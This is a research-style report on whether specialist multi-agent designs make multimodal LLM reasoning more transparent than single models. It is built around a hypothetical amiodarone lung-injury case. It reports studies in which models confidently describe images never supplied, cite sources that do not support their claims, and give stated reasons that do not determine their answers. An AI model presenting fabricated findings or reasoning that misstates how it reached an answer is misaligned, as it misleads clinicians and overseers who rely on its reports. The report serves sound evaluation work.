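# Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Language Model Systems: Which Makes Multimodal Reasoning More Transparent?

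## The two designs and the case for specialists

Multimodal reasoning means drawing one conclusion from several kinds of input (*modalities*), such as photographs and a police report, or a scan, a blood test and a doctor's note. Engineers can build a multimodal system on large language models in two basic ways. They can give every input to one model, which writes its analysis and answer in a single pass. Or they can give each input to a separate *specialist agent* and have another agent, the *orchestrator*, collect the specialists' reports and write the answer. People who favour the second design often call it more transparent because it leaves a written record of what each part of the system found.

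A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece in response to an input. It learns its rules through training rather than having them written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training adjusts the strength of the connections between many layers of simple processing nodes, or "neurons", until the outputs improve. During training, the network forms internal representations of patterns. In an image model, early layers might detect edges and deeper ones faces or whole objects. The name "language model" is now a little misleading, since some models, such as GPT-5, take images and audio as well as text.

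A model's *context* is everything it can read when it produces its output: the instructions, the question, the inputs and the text it has generated so far. Many current models write out intermediate steps before or alongside the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. *Reasoning text* is a plainer name that leaves open whether the steps produced the answer.

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) distinguishes a standalone model from a single-agent system, where one model uses tools such as a search engine, and from a multi-agent system, where agents also send messages to one another. This report distinguishes agents by their context, because that is the useful distinction for transparency. An *agent* here is a language model call, or a loop of calls, with its own instructions and context. Two agents may run on the same model. In a *single-agent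 design*, one model receives all modalities and produces the analysis and conclusion in one generation. This includes systems the survey would call standalone models.

### A patient on amiodarone

A hypothetical patient arrives at a hospital short of breath. Chest images show patchy shadows in both lungs, but blood tests show no clear sign of infection. Another doctor's note says the patient has taken amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, for a year. Amiodarone can injure the lungs. *Amiodarone-Induced Pulmonary Toxicity Presenting as Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure*, a case report, states that this happens in 1–5% of patients and that the injury often mimics infection.

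None of the three inputs is enough by itself. According to *Amiodarone-Induced Pulmonary Toxicity Presenting as Unilateral Fibrosis*, no single test confirms the condition, and doctors diagnose it largely by excluding other causes. For a rarer form of the injury, *Amiodarone-induced granulomatous lung injury mimicking organizing pneumonia* describes doctors reconstructing the history of drug exposure and interpreting it alongside the images and other tests. Doctors can easily miss the link to the drug. *Variable radiographic and histologic presentations of amiodarone‐related interstitial lung disease* includes a 62-year-old man whose doctors were treating a fast-moving pneumonia in both lungs. Every test for microbes was negative, and broad-spectrum antibiotics did little. The doctors learned only on further questioning that he was taking amiodarone, which another hospital had prescribed.

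This is *joint evidence*, information available only from reading two modalities together. The shadows alone suggest pneumonia, and the note alone suggests a heart patient on a common drug.

### Everything to one model

In the single-agent design, software places the images, the table of blood results and the note in one context, with an instruction to give the most likely diagnosis and explain it. The output might be:

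> Both lungs show patchy shadows. The blood tests give little support for pneumonia, the usual suspicion. The patient has taken amiodarone for a year, and amiodarone can cause shadows like these. Drug injury is the most likely diagnosis. Infection and heart failure still need ruling out.

The answer is readable and sensible, but it includes no description of the images based on the images alone. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways images enter such a model. In "late fusion", a separate encoder turns the image into numerical features, and another trained layer maps these into the space where the language model represents words. In "early fusion", the model splits the image into small units and processes them with the text in shared layers. Either way, the network combines the image and the note as numbers,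 and the model already had the word "amiodarone" in its context when it wrote the sentence about patchy shadows.

The presence of an image in the context also doesn't prove that the system used it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) points out that a system given an image and a question can still answer from the text alone. It counts modalities as really coordinated only if the system performs better with several of them than it can with any single one. This criterion tests a system over many cases, so it cannot settle whether the shadows mattered for this patient, which is what a doctor reading one answer needs to know.

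### One specialist per input

In the specialist design the orchestrator reads the question, decides which inputs matter and assigns each to a specialist. Every specialist works in its own context and passes on only a *specialist report*, a piece of text or a structured record. The orchestrator combines the reports into the final output, the *synthesis*. The same patient might yield:

The image report describes patchy shadows in both lungs, compatible with infection, fluid or inflammation. The blood report shows no clear sign of infection. The note report lists an irregular heartbeat and one year of amiodarone. In the synthesis, drug injury to the lungs is the most likely diagnosis because the patient is on long-term amiodarone and the laboratory results do not support infection, but infection and heart failure still need to be ruled out.

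The conclusion is the same as before, but the *trace* (the stored record of inputs, reasoning text, reports and outputs from one run) now includes a description of the images by an agent that never received the note.

*Agent-Omni* (2025), from researchers at Amazon and two universities in Rochester, New York, spells the procedure out. Its example is a file on a road accident: photographs, a dash-cam video, a recording of the emergency call, a police report and an insurance report. The user wants one summary. The orchestrator, which the developers call the master agent, works in four stages:

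1. Perception: it describes each input briefly in JSON, a structured text format.
2. Reasoning: it states what the user wants and writes sub-questions for each modality.
3. Execution: a designated model answers each sub-question, and the software stores every question with its answer.
4. Decision: it combines the answers, then marks the result as final or writes suggestions for another round. The default limit is three rounds.

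Claude 3.7 Sonnet serves as the master agent and as the specialist for images and video, while DeepSeek R1 handles text and Qwen2.5 Omni handles audio. A specialist therefore need not be a different or better model than the master agent; it differs in the input it receives. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't accept audio, the emergency call can reach the final answer only as text from another model.

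Other systems vary the routing. In *DentAgent* (2026), which answers dental questions, specialists post their evidence to a shared "blackboard", and the orchestrator chooses which specialist to call next based on the evidence posted so far. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (2025) follows the specialist design closely. Separate agents handle endoscopy images, laboratory results and other inputs, and a core agent writes the final report from their outputs. Hospital records usually contain the team's conclusion but omit the individual specialists' reasoning, so the developers trained the system on summaries for each modality that a language model had extracted from finished team reports. The writers of those reports already knew the diagnosis, although each summary should describe only its own input.

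### Mixed forms

Many systems fall between the two designs. The simplest is a single model instructed to write separate sections on the images, the blood tests and the note before it concludes. The result looks like a set of specialist reports, but the model has the note in its context while it writes the image section. It may well write "shadows typical of drug injury" where an image specialist would have written "shadows compatible with infection, fluid or inflammation".

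The other common hybrid gives the orchestrator the raw inputs as well as the reports. In *SciOrch* (2026), a system for scientific questions with pictures, a small vision-language model sends one sub-question at a time to a larger commercial model. At every step, the small model has the original images, the original question and the full history of which model gave each answer. This protects against a faulty report, since the orchestrator can check the images itself. It also makes the synthesis harder to trace. If the synthesis mentions shadows at the base of the lungs and no report does, the detail presumably came from the orchestrator's own reading of the images, which no document records.

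*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, a system for decisions about heart patients that combines the two designs. Its reasoning agent reads the clinical record directly but receives the examination data as findings from specialist models, each with a numerical weight. The weight is the specialist's confidence multiplied by one minus its conflict score, divided by the sum of the same product over all specialists. Confidence is an average of the probabilities that the specialist model gave to the pieces of its own text, and the conflict score measures how far its finding differs in meaning from the others. Suppose three specialists are equally confident, but two agree closely and have conflict scores of 0.25, while the other differs and has a score of 0.40. The differing specialist's weight falls from 33% to about 29%. With only two specialists,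 the conflict scores are always equal and cancel out, so the weights depend only on confidence.

The trace shows these weights to several decimal places, but the software only adds them to the reasoning agent's prompt as annotations. Nothing forces the agent to follow them, and the trace cannot show whether the agent did.

### From workaround to choice

Researchers first delegated to specialists out of necessity rather than for transparency. In late 2022 and 2023 the leading language models accepted only text, so handling pictures or sound required other models. Li, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models*, date the start of this wave to VISPROG, in which GPT-3 wrote small programs that called vision tools. Visual ChatGPT, MM-REACT, ViperGPT and HuggingGPT followed within months, and AudioGPT did the same for speech and music. In MM-REACT, ChatGPT received an image only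 as a file path. Captioning, face-detection and text-recognition models processed the image, and the software turned their results into text for ChatGPT. Li and colleagues already wondered what would happen once the controlling language model could take images directly. Mokaria and colleagues trace a subsequent shift from this "delegated perception" towards fusion inside one model, largely because converting images and sound into words loses information.

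### The claim of transparency

Models can now take images directly, so an engineer needs a reason to delegate. The reason may be accuracy, existing specialist tools or transparency. Radiology researchers Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the transparency argument briefly in their review, *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*. They write that a single language model can be exceedingly difficult to understand, whereas agents communicate in ordinary language, "making the reasoning process more transparent and interpretable". They add that people can check the work at handoffs between agents, and that logs of each agent's contribution would help to assign responsibility after an error. Their example divides the labour by task, with one agent searching the literature and another judging draft answers, but the argument also applies to a division by modality.

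*Agent-Omni* similarly argues that its system's written plan makes the process "explicit and interpretable", and that pairing sub-questions with answers keeps intermediate results "easily traceable". Wang and colleagues describe "explicit collaboration chains" and compare their system to a hospital's multidisciplinary team, where specialists gather the evidence and the attending physician synthesizes it.

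This argument has considerable merit. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis of amiodarone injury can compare the image report with the images and judge that step alone. If the image agent overlooked the shadows, the doctor can find the omission in its report. A single model's answer mixes the description of the images with the case for a diagnosis.

But these arguments are based on how the systems work, and the accompanying measurements concern other things. The four research questions in *Agent-Omni* cover accuracy, efficiency, the choice of models and the number of rounds. On Daily-Omni, a test that combines sound and video, the system scored 60.0% against 53.7% for Qwen2.5 Omni alone, but took 16.7 seconds per question instead of 0.27. That gain combines the effect of the design with that of stronger models. On the image benchmark MMMU, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete by itself, it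 and Agent-Omni both scored 70.37%. The experiments did not test whether a person could follow the record better. Salehi and colleagues draw mostly on studies of accuracy and of hallucination (plausible but false output), and later in their review they concede that the complexity of multi-agent systems may make them harder to interpret than single-agent ones.

Their contrast also mistakenly compares two different kinds of transparency. A single language model is hard to understand in the sense that its *activations*, the numbers that flow through its neurons during a run, mean nothing to an ordinary reader. Interpretability researchers study them with special tools. Agents that communicate in plain language are easy to understand in the sense that anyone can read their messages. But each agent is itself a language model with activations just as obscure, and a system of one orchestrator and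 three specialists has at least four sets of them. The single model also writes reasoning text that anyone can read. A fair comparison would look at the text from both designs, or at the activations in both. Specialists add more text, at more points in the process, but don't reveal what happens inside any of the models.

### Five premises

The advocates therefore need five premises to show that this extra text explains the conclusion and does so better than a single model's own account would.

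1. *Each report rests on its own modality.* Separate contexts help here but do not guarantee it. An orchestrator that asks the image specialist to look for signs of amiodarone injury has already leaked the note. *Traceability*, a recorded link from a statement in the conclusion to the evidence it cites, is worth little if the cited report took its content from elsewhere. Can anyone establish which input a statement really came from?

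2. *The reports determine the answer.* The general term is *faithfulness*: the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer. An orchestrator could settle on drug injury as soon as "amiodarone" turns up and then cite the image report for show. HetMedAgent's weights raise the same doubt in numerical form.

3. *The reports contain what the decision needs.* This is *sufficiency*, and joint evidence puts it under strain. The agent that reads the note has no idea that the lungs are in question. If it reports "irregular heartbeat, on treatment", the name of the drug is gone before the orchestrator can connect it to the shadows. How often does this happen, and can a specialist know in advance what another will need?

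4. *The synthesis keeps it.* A report may include the year on amiodarone and the final text may leave it out. *Retention* is the share of decision-relevant detail in the reports that survives into the synthesis.

5. *A reader can use the record to find errors.* Suppose the system diagnoses pneumonia. Somebody has to work out from the trace whether the image agent, the note agent or the orchestrator went wrong, and more text can make that search longer as well as better informed.

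A detail is harder to recover when a specialist's report omits it than when only the synthesis does. A doctor can find a detail missing from the synthesis by opening the reports, so a breach of the fourth premise mostly hurts people who read only the synthesis. If the detail is missing from the reports too, the doctor has to go back to the raw inputs and redo the specialist's work.

The second and fifth premises also apply to the single-agent design, since its reasoning text may be unfaithful or hard to check. The third and fourth don't apply in this form, because the single agent draws its conclusion from the evidence without intermediate reports. Specialists therefore separate the evidence more cleanly but add two places where evidence can be lost. Testing whether their explanations are better on balance requires a *matched comparison*, in which both designs get the same model, inputs,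 instructions and amount of computation. A better explanation must also be useful to whoever oversees the system, whether that is a doctor with ten minutes or a program that monitors thousands of traces.

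## Tracing a conclusion back to its modality

Suppose a doctor reading the amiodarone case wants to know where "patchy shadows in both lungs" came from. In a traceable system, the statement carries a link to a piece of evidence, here the chest images. That link can succeed or fail at three levels:

- *Existence*: the cited item is really in the patient's file.
- *Support*: the item says what the statement claims.
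- *Influence*: the item affected the answer, which would have been different without it.

A conclusion is traceable if every factual statement in it has a recorded link to at least one item, every linked item exists, and the linked items together support the statement. Influence is a question of faithfulness, and answering it takes experiments, such as deleting an item and running the system again. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws the same line: a source can support a statement even though the model never relied on it. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe an answer with a clean citation audit in which one cited document had little effect and seven uncited ones did change the output. (Their threshold counts about half of the documents as influential by design, so the seven are less striking than they sound.)

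It is much easier for a model to cite a source that exists than one that supports its claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with links. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked, but the linked page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. A program that checks only whether links work would have given GPT-5.4 a perfect score, yet fewer than half of its claims were judged to be supported. The scoring was strict, because a link at the end of a passage was checked against every uncited sentence before it, and the judge, a language model, failed uncertain cases. The results also may not carry over to a patient's file, which is much smaller than the web.

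A source may also support a claim only partly. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) grades citations on five levels because an answer can take a claim from a real source and drop a critical qualifier or reverse its direction. If the blood report reads "no clear sign of infection" and the synthesis turns this into "infection excluded", the claim is wrong even though it links to the correct report.

### What isolation guarantees

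A blood specialist that never received the chest images cannot have taken its finding from them. Write its report as

R = f(B, P, θ, ε),

where B is the blood tests, P the prompt, θ what the model learned in training and ε the randomness in generating text. The images do not appear in the formula. Blood reports and images will still agree across many patients, since the same illness affects both, but any connection has to run through B, provided that nobody used the images to write P.

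An engineer can confirm this from the software and its logs without trusting anything the model writes about itself. The single-agent design offers no such guarantee. For tracing, this is the best argument for specialists.

But the guarantee only rules sources out. A specialist's output still depends on its training, θ, so it can invent a finding from general knowledge. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With additional instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most did so 90–100% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro leaned towards disease, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common answers.

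If the chest images fail to upload, the image specialist may still report patchy shadows. The orchestrator then receives a normal-looking report, and the trace lists the chest images as the source of a fabricated finding, even though the isolation between agents worked as intended.

Software can catch this failure by recording what each specialist received. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a standard audit record, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which includes a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and evidence hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so a missing or altered image would show up as a missing or different hash. A matching hash does not show that the model used the image.

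### How isolation fails

The prompt is the easiest way for information from one modality to leak into the analysis of another. Agent-Omni's orchestrator writes its questions after describing every input, so any question can reveal what the other inputs contain, as one about amiodarone injury would. Such a pointed question may still be useful, because it may help a specialist notice a faint sign. Before asking it, the system should get a blind description with a neutral question, such as "Describe the lungs", and store that description with both questions.

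The prompt for HetMedAgent's orchestrator likewise includes an instruction to give each specialist the relevant patient context along with its task. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the specialist for electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) was a small network that accepts only an image, so it could not receive this context. A general language model in the same role would process the patient's history before the ECG. Context can also be present in the input itself, since a laboratory form may include the referring doctor's suspicion in its comment box.

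Shared memory is a second route. In *DentAgent*, each specialist receives its assignment, the whole case and the current blackboard, so the agent for X-rays can read what the agent for photographs found. Across 4,979 runs, *AgentLeak* (2026) reports privacy violation rates of 57.8% for shared memory and messages between agents, against 27.2% for final outputs. The benchmark measures leaks of sensitive data, not contaminated findings, but the channels are the same, and someone who audits only final outputs would miss most of what passes through them.

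Discussion between agents also makes them less independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs et al., 2026) compared groups of 25 agents that discussed contested topics for ten rounds with the same agents working alone. The groups ended with less varied opinions in 98 of 108 runs, although the solo agents also lost 44% of their variance on average. The numbers may not carry over to medical evidence, because the models were small and the questions had no correct answer. The mechanism should still apply, because once the image specialist has read the note specialist's report, its revised report draws on both the image and the note.

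The remedy is to store the reports before any discussion. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system for psychiatric follow-up, where agents for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep each write an appraisal before they can read the others. The system keeps the originals after later revisions. This protects each agent's first appraisal from the others' opinions, but it doesn't separate modalities, because all four agents read the same sensor data.

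### Three ways to keep the evidence

The evidence record in *DentAgent* is unusually detailed. The software converts each specialist's output into a record with seven fields. Applied to the chest images, a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Abnormal shadows in the lungs |
| Finding | Patchy shadows |
| Location | Both lungs |
| Specialist | Image agent |
| Tool | Model that marks abnormal regions |
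| Quality | Adequate, slight blurring |
| Limitations | Cannot distinguish infection, fluid and inflammation |

The target identifies the question the finding answers. The location shows the doctor where to look, so support is much quicker to check than it would be with a link to a whole image. The record also names the specialist and tool, so an engineer who discovers a faulty tool can find every other case that used it. Quality and limitations preserve the qualifiers that a synthesis might drop. One weakness is that the conversion standardizes terms and levels of detail, so a record is already an edited version of the specialist's output. If "patchy shadows" became "consolidation", a word many doctors associate with pneumonia, the doctor would need the original wording to notice the change.

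The software then links records about the same target. *Supporting* records give independent evidence for one conclusion, *complementary* records describe different aspects, *redundant* records repeat an observation, and *conflicting* records are incompatible. Whether two records count as one piece of evidence or two depends on whether they are redundant or supporting, and the shared blackboard makes this harder to judge. Suppose the image agent reads "amiodarone for one year" on the blackboard and then reports "shadows typical of drug injury". The software could link the two records as supporting even though the second is partly based on the first.

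When records conflict, the system compares how directly and reliably each one addresses the target, rather than taking a majority vote. It retains all the records, and if it has no good reason to prefer one, the disagreement stays on the blackboard. The final answer reports an unresolved conflict only if the task allows uncertainty as an answer. Although the blackboard keeps a good record, the paper does not describe any step that attaches records to individual sentences of the answer, and its experiments score only the final answers.

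*ATRIA* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of the link between a conclusion and its modality in a system that writes ECG reports. Each stage stores its output as an "artifact", and the software ties each section of the report to the artifacts behind it. Laboratory values have their own slot. In one demonstration, a user added a mildly raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), and the system redrafted the clinical impression to say that recent heart injury could not be excluded, citing the troponin as a reason. A separate Review Agent compares the draft with the artifacts and flags unsupported statements.

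In another demonstration, the Review Agent flagged a recommendation for repeated troponin tests because the guidelines cited for it were in none of the artifacts. It also flagged a remark about the limited sensitivity of certain ECG criteria. In a third example, the draft called a QTc (a measure of how long the heart takes to recover electrically after each beat) of 444 milliseconds borderline and gave cutoffs of 450 for men and 460 for women. The Review Agent found the 444 in the artifacts but not the cutoffs, so it marked the statement as partly supported. Its published comment does not point out that the statement contradicts itself, since 444 is below both cutoffs.

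Hong and colleagues present demonstrations but no error rates, so how often the Review Agent misses something is unknown. It runs on GPT-5 mini, as does the agent that writes the report, so both may overlook the same things. All the agents also read from and write to the same store. ATRIA therefore records where its statements came from but does not isolate the agents that make them.

HetMedAgent reduces disagreement to a conflict score that reflects only difference in meaning, so it cannot separate conflicting findings from complementary ones. "Patchy shadows in both lungs" and "amiodarone for one year" have little meaning in common and might well score as a conflict, although the diagnosis depends on combining them. The score was also supposed to adjust the specialists' weights, but it never changed a weight in either of Wang and colleagues' experiments. The experiment on heart patients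 used two specialists, whose scores cancel out, and the one on chest X-rays used a single specialist, which left nothing to compare.

The conflict score helps decide when a clinician should review a case. The software averages three numbers: one minus the highest specialist confidence, the mean conflict score, and a measure of how loosely the reasoning steps fit together. If the average is above 0.5, the software sends the case to a clinician, which happened in 114 of 613 cases. The average can stay below 0.5 even when the findings conflict as much as the scale allows, provided one specialist is confident and the reasoning is coherent. For example, if the highest confidence is 0.9, the mean conflict score is 1, and the looseness measure is 0.2, the average is (0.1 + 1 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.43, and the software doesn't send the case to a clinician.

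The reasoning agent must summarize the findings from each modality, but its output format has no field for evidence identifiers. A doctor who wants to trace a sentence to its source has to match its wording to a specialist's finding.

### How far a single agent gets

Evidence identifiers can work without specialist agents. Software can label every item before the model receives it, and the prompt can instruct the model to cite the labels. Koh and colleagues use labels such as UID179-SLEEP-23#03, which gives the patient, the type of data, the week and the item. A program can then look up each cited label. Their single-agent baseline used the same labels, and at most 0.0112% of citations were invalid in any version they tested. This figure measures only whether the cited items exist, not whether they support the claims.

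Labels work better for tables and notes than for images. A label for a blood value points to a single entry that anyone can compare with the claim, but a label for a chest image points to the whole image unless the system also records a region. Systems with specialist agents have the same problem one step earlier, when the image agent writes its report.

A single agent can achieve existence and support for ordinary observations if it uses labels and a required section for each modality, but it cannot show that the note didn't influence the section on the images. How much this matters depends on the statement and the reader. A doctor can look at the images and confirm that there are patchy shadows, whatever prompted the model to mention them. But "typical of drug injury" is a judgement, and a doctor who isn't a radiologist may take it as independent confirmation of a suspicion that came from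 the note.

An engineer could recover some isolation by giving a single model the images first, storing its description of them, and only then adding the blood tests and the note. The model would write that description without seeing the other data, as a specialist would. Only the first modality benefits, because the images would still be in the model's context when it described the note. This is no longer the single-agent design as defined here, but it shows that isolation depends on what the model has received when it writes, not on the number of agents.

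The table compares a single agent that uses identifiers with strictly isolated specialists:

| Claim | Single agent | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Both lungs show patchy shadows | Chest images, with the note in context | Image report, then chest images, without the note |
| The blood tests show no clear sign of infection | Blood table, with the images and note in context | Blood report, then blood table, without the images or note |
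| The patient has taken amiodarone for a year | Medication line in the note | Note report, then medication line in the note |
| Amiodarone can cause shadows like these | No source | No source |
| Drug injury is the most likely diagnosis | Images, blood table and note | All three reports |
| Infection and heart failure still need ruling out | Images and blood table | Image report, which lists infection and fluid, and blood report |

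When specialists report to an orchestrator, tracing a conclusion back to its modality takes an extra step. The orchestrator must represent the specialists' reports accurately, and the specialists must represent their inputs accurately. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked both steps in systems that research a question on the web. In one system, an agent that summarized a single page at a time made mistakes in only 0.9% of sampled sentences. In another, AI-Q, the component that summarized all the pages from a search made mistakes in 62%. The systems differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a specialist with one input usually reports it accurately. The orchestrator is less reliable. It introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, of which about 31% were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes.

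Neither design has a source for the claim that amiodarone can cause shadows like these. The claim is true, but it comes from the model's training rather than the patient's file. Because it connects the note to the images, neither conclusion is fully traceable by the definition above. ATRIA's Review Agent should flag the claim, and its Literature Agent, which searches a knowledge base curated by medical specialists, could attach a passage to it if that knowledge base covered the drug. A single agent could use the same search.

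## Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

The synthesis for the amiodarone patient gives two reasons for diagnosing drug injury: the patient has taken the drug for a year, and the blood tests don't support infection. Both statements are true and link to the right report, but they are *faithful* reasons only to the extent that the answer depends on them. If it depends on the blood tests, a report of clear infection should make the orchestrator less likely to diagnose drug injury.

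Some researchers use "faithful" differently. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a reasoning step faithful if the available evidence supports it. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, ask whether the steps that describe an image match the image. Neither check tests whether the steps influenced the answer. Uppaal and colleagues also found models that reached correct answers after misdescribing the image, so those answers presumably came from something other than the description.

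### Removing an input

The simplest test of influence is to take one modality away and run the system again. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025), Agarwal writes the effect of modality m as

Δf = |f(x) − f(x without m)|,

where x is the full set of inputs, f is the output, and a neutral stand-in such as a blank image or an empty note replaces m. A diagnosis is not a number, but the share of repeated runs that reach it is. Suppose a system diagnoses drug injury in 18 of 20 runs on the full file, in 16 of 20 with blank chest images, and in 1 of 20 with an empty note. The effect of the images is |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.10 and the effect of the note is |0.90 − 0.05| = 0.85. The note decided almost everything, however carefully the answer describes the shadows.

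Agarwal describes a hypothetical system that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. The system relies on the phrase "common cold" in the note and ignores the X-ray, which shows no pneumonia. But one explanation tool marks regions of the lungs and another highlights words in the note, so the clinician assumes that the system used both. Specialist reports can mislead in the same way, because an image report beside a note report looks like two sources of evidence for the diagnosis even if only one affected it.

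Agarwal proposes a rule to detect such cases: ΔE ≥ αΔf − β. Here ΔE is how much the explanation for a modality changes when the modality is removed, and α and β are constants. The rule detects an explanation that leaves out a real influence, but it misses the X-ray case, because any explanation satisfies it when Δf is zero. To detect that case, the rule would also need an upper limit on ΔE.

The removal test has weaknesses. If the note and a referral letter both mention amiodarone, removing either one may change nothing, even though the diagnosis depended on the drug. The result also depends on how the input is removed. Asadi and colleagues, whose models described images that nobody had supplied, found that the models answered questions markedly worse when told to guess without an image than when the image was removed without telling them. Even a large effect shows only that the images mattered,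 since the model might have reacted to an enlarged heart that its explanation never mentions.

### Editing a report

An engineer can test the explanation by editing it. The engineer replaces the intermediate report M with an edited version M\*, keeps the input X the same, and checks whether the answer Y changes as M\* implies.

Suppose a hospital has 100 files like the amiodarone patient's, and the reports in all of them point to drug injury. The system diagnoses drug injury in 90. The engineer now edits one report at a time in those 90 files and counts how often the system gives up the diagnosis. All the numbers are invented:

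| Change to the reports | Orchestrator has only the reports | Orchestrator also has the raw inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 3 | 3 |
| Note report: "amiodarone for one year" becomes "no regular medication" | 84 | 45 |
| Image report: "patchy shadows" becomes "clear lungs" | 58 | 30 |

The second run measures noise, since a language model can change its answer even when nothing is edited. When amiodarone is removed from the report on the note, the orchestrator that receives only the reports nearly always changes its diagnosis, because nothing else in its context mentions the drug. The orchestrator that also receives the raw inputs keeps its diagnosis half the time, because the word "amiodarone" is still in the original note.

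The orchestrator can also reach its answer without relying on the image report. When that report is edited and the raw images are unavailable, the orchestrator still diagnoses drug injury in 32 of 90 files. It learned in training that amiodarone can injure the lungs, so it makes this diagnosis for a breathless patient on amiodarone whatever the image report says.

Before the edits, the answers agreed with the reports in 90 of 100 files for both systems, so an evaluation that only compares finished reports with finished answers would score them equally. For the edited note report, the answers agreed both before and after the edit in 84 of 100 files when the system had only the reports, and in 45 of 100 when it had the raw inputs.

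Ignoring a false report can be good judgement. The orchestrator that keeps "drug injury" because the original note mentions amiodarone is right about the patient. It may well be more accurate than a system that follows its reports, but its reports are a worse explanation of what it did.

### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

The experimental case for specialists goes back to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues. Breaking a task into subtasks was already a familiar way to improve accuracy. They made the new claim that answering the subtasks in separate contexts makes the reasoning more faithful.

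"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compared three ways for one model, related to Claude 1.3, to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four text datasets. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step. In the second method, it wrote subquestions and answered them in the same context. In the third, factored decomposition, it wrote subquestions, answered each in a fresh context, and then combined the answers. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asked when each band had formed and compared 1996 with 2004. When a context contains only "When was the band Paramore formed?", the model has little opportunity to change the date to suit a preferred conclusion.

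The researchers then inserted a mistake into one step of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. They cut the reasoning short to find out how early the model settled on its final answer. They also added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
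|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts gave the best result on all three tests of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four points. Of the 24-point gain on inserted mistakes, 19 points came from the subquestion format alone, which a single agent can use too. Separation accounted for most of the gain on the other two tests. The resistance to suggestion is probably the most relevant result for medicine, where the file often includes the referring doctor's suspicion. Suggestions still had some effect, probably because the model rereads the original question when it combines the answers. A subtler bias, where every example in the prompt had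 "A" as its correct answer, produced no clear difference between the methods.

In the test with inserted mistakes, a model that continues in one context can correct a mistake, but the test counts this as ignoring its own reasoning. Separate contexts may therefore appear more faithful partly because they are worse at recovering from errors. If the image specialist is wrong, an orchestrator that relies on its report will also be wrong.

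Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, now more than three years old, on text questions divided by subquestion rather than by modality. Their result makes it plausible that specialist reports influence the answer more than a single agent's reasoning does, but it doesn't show how much the reports influence the answer in a current multimodal system.

### Edited reasoning, unchanged answers

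Later experiments have concentrated on the last step, from intermediate results to answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate results into the answer, so each edit to those results has exactly one correct consequence. In one task, the model marks a chemistry student's work against a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points, and adds up the score. If someone flips an item from true to false, the score should fall by that item's points. The other tasks are checking claims through a series of yes-or-no questions, checking statements against tables, and predicting the output of short programs by tracing their variables.

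The experiment covered 12 open-weight models, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. In claim checking, the models' answers usually matched their own checklists but often failed to follow an edited one. The answers matched about 70% of the time before the edit, but both before and after it in fewer than half of cases. The gap between these two rates averaged around 20 percentage points in three of the four tasks.

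Larger models were not consistently better. In the grading task, where a model can hardly work out the score without the checklist, the strongest models had small gaps. In the programming task, however, they could compute the result directly from the code. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases, but agreed both before and after an edit in only 16%. In a medical system, a more capable orchestrator with the raw file might likewise rely less on its specialists.

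The models also followed an edit that introduced an error more readily than one that corrected an error, so a doctor who fixes a wrong report may not get a better diagnosis. The comparison isn't quite even, because corrections only apply to cases where the model had already made a mistake, and those were probably harder.

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Stronger instructions.* Telling the model to trust the edited record above everything else helped in some tasks and hurt in others. For Qwen3-8B, agreement before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in claim checking.
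- *Training.* They rewarded answers that followed the edited record. This raised the same model's grading result to 73%. In claim checking its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, while its agreement before and after edits stayed at about 30%. The model became more accurate without becoming more faithful.
- *An external tool.* The model passed the record to a program, and the program computed the answer. The gap fell below three points in most cases.

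The external tool works because it takes the final decision away from the model. A hospital could use one for a clinical score that adds up blood values, but no comparable program exists for deciding whether patchy shadows and a year of amiodarone indicate drug injury.

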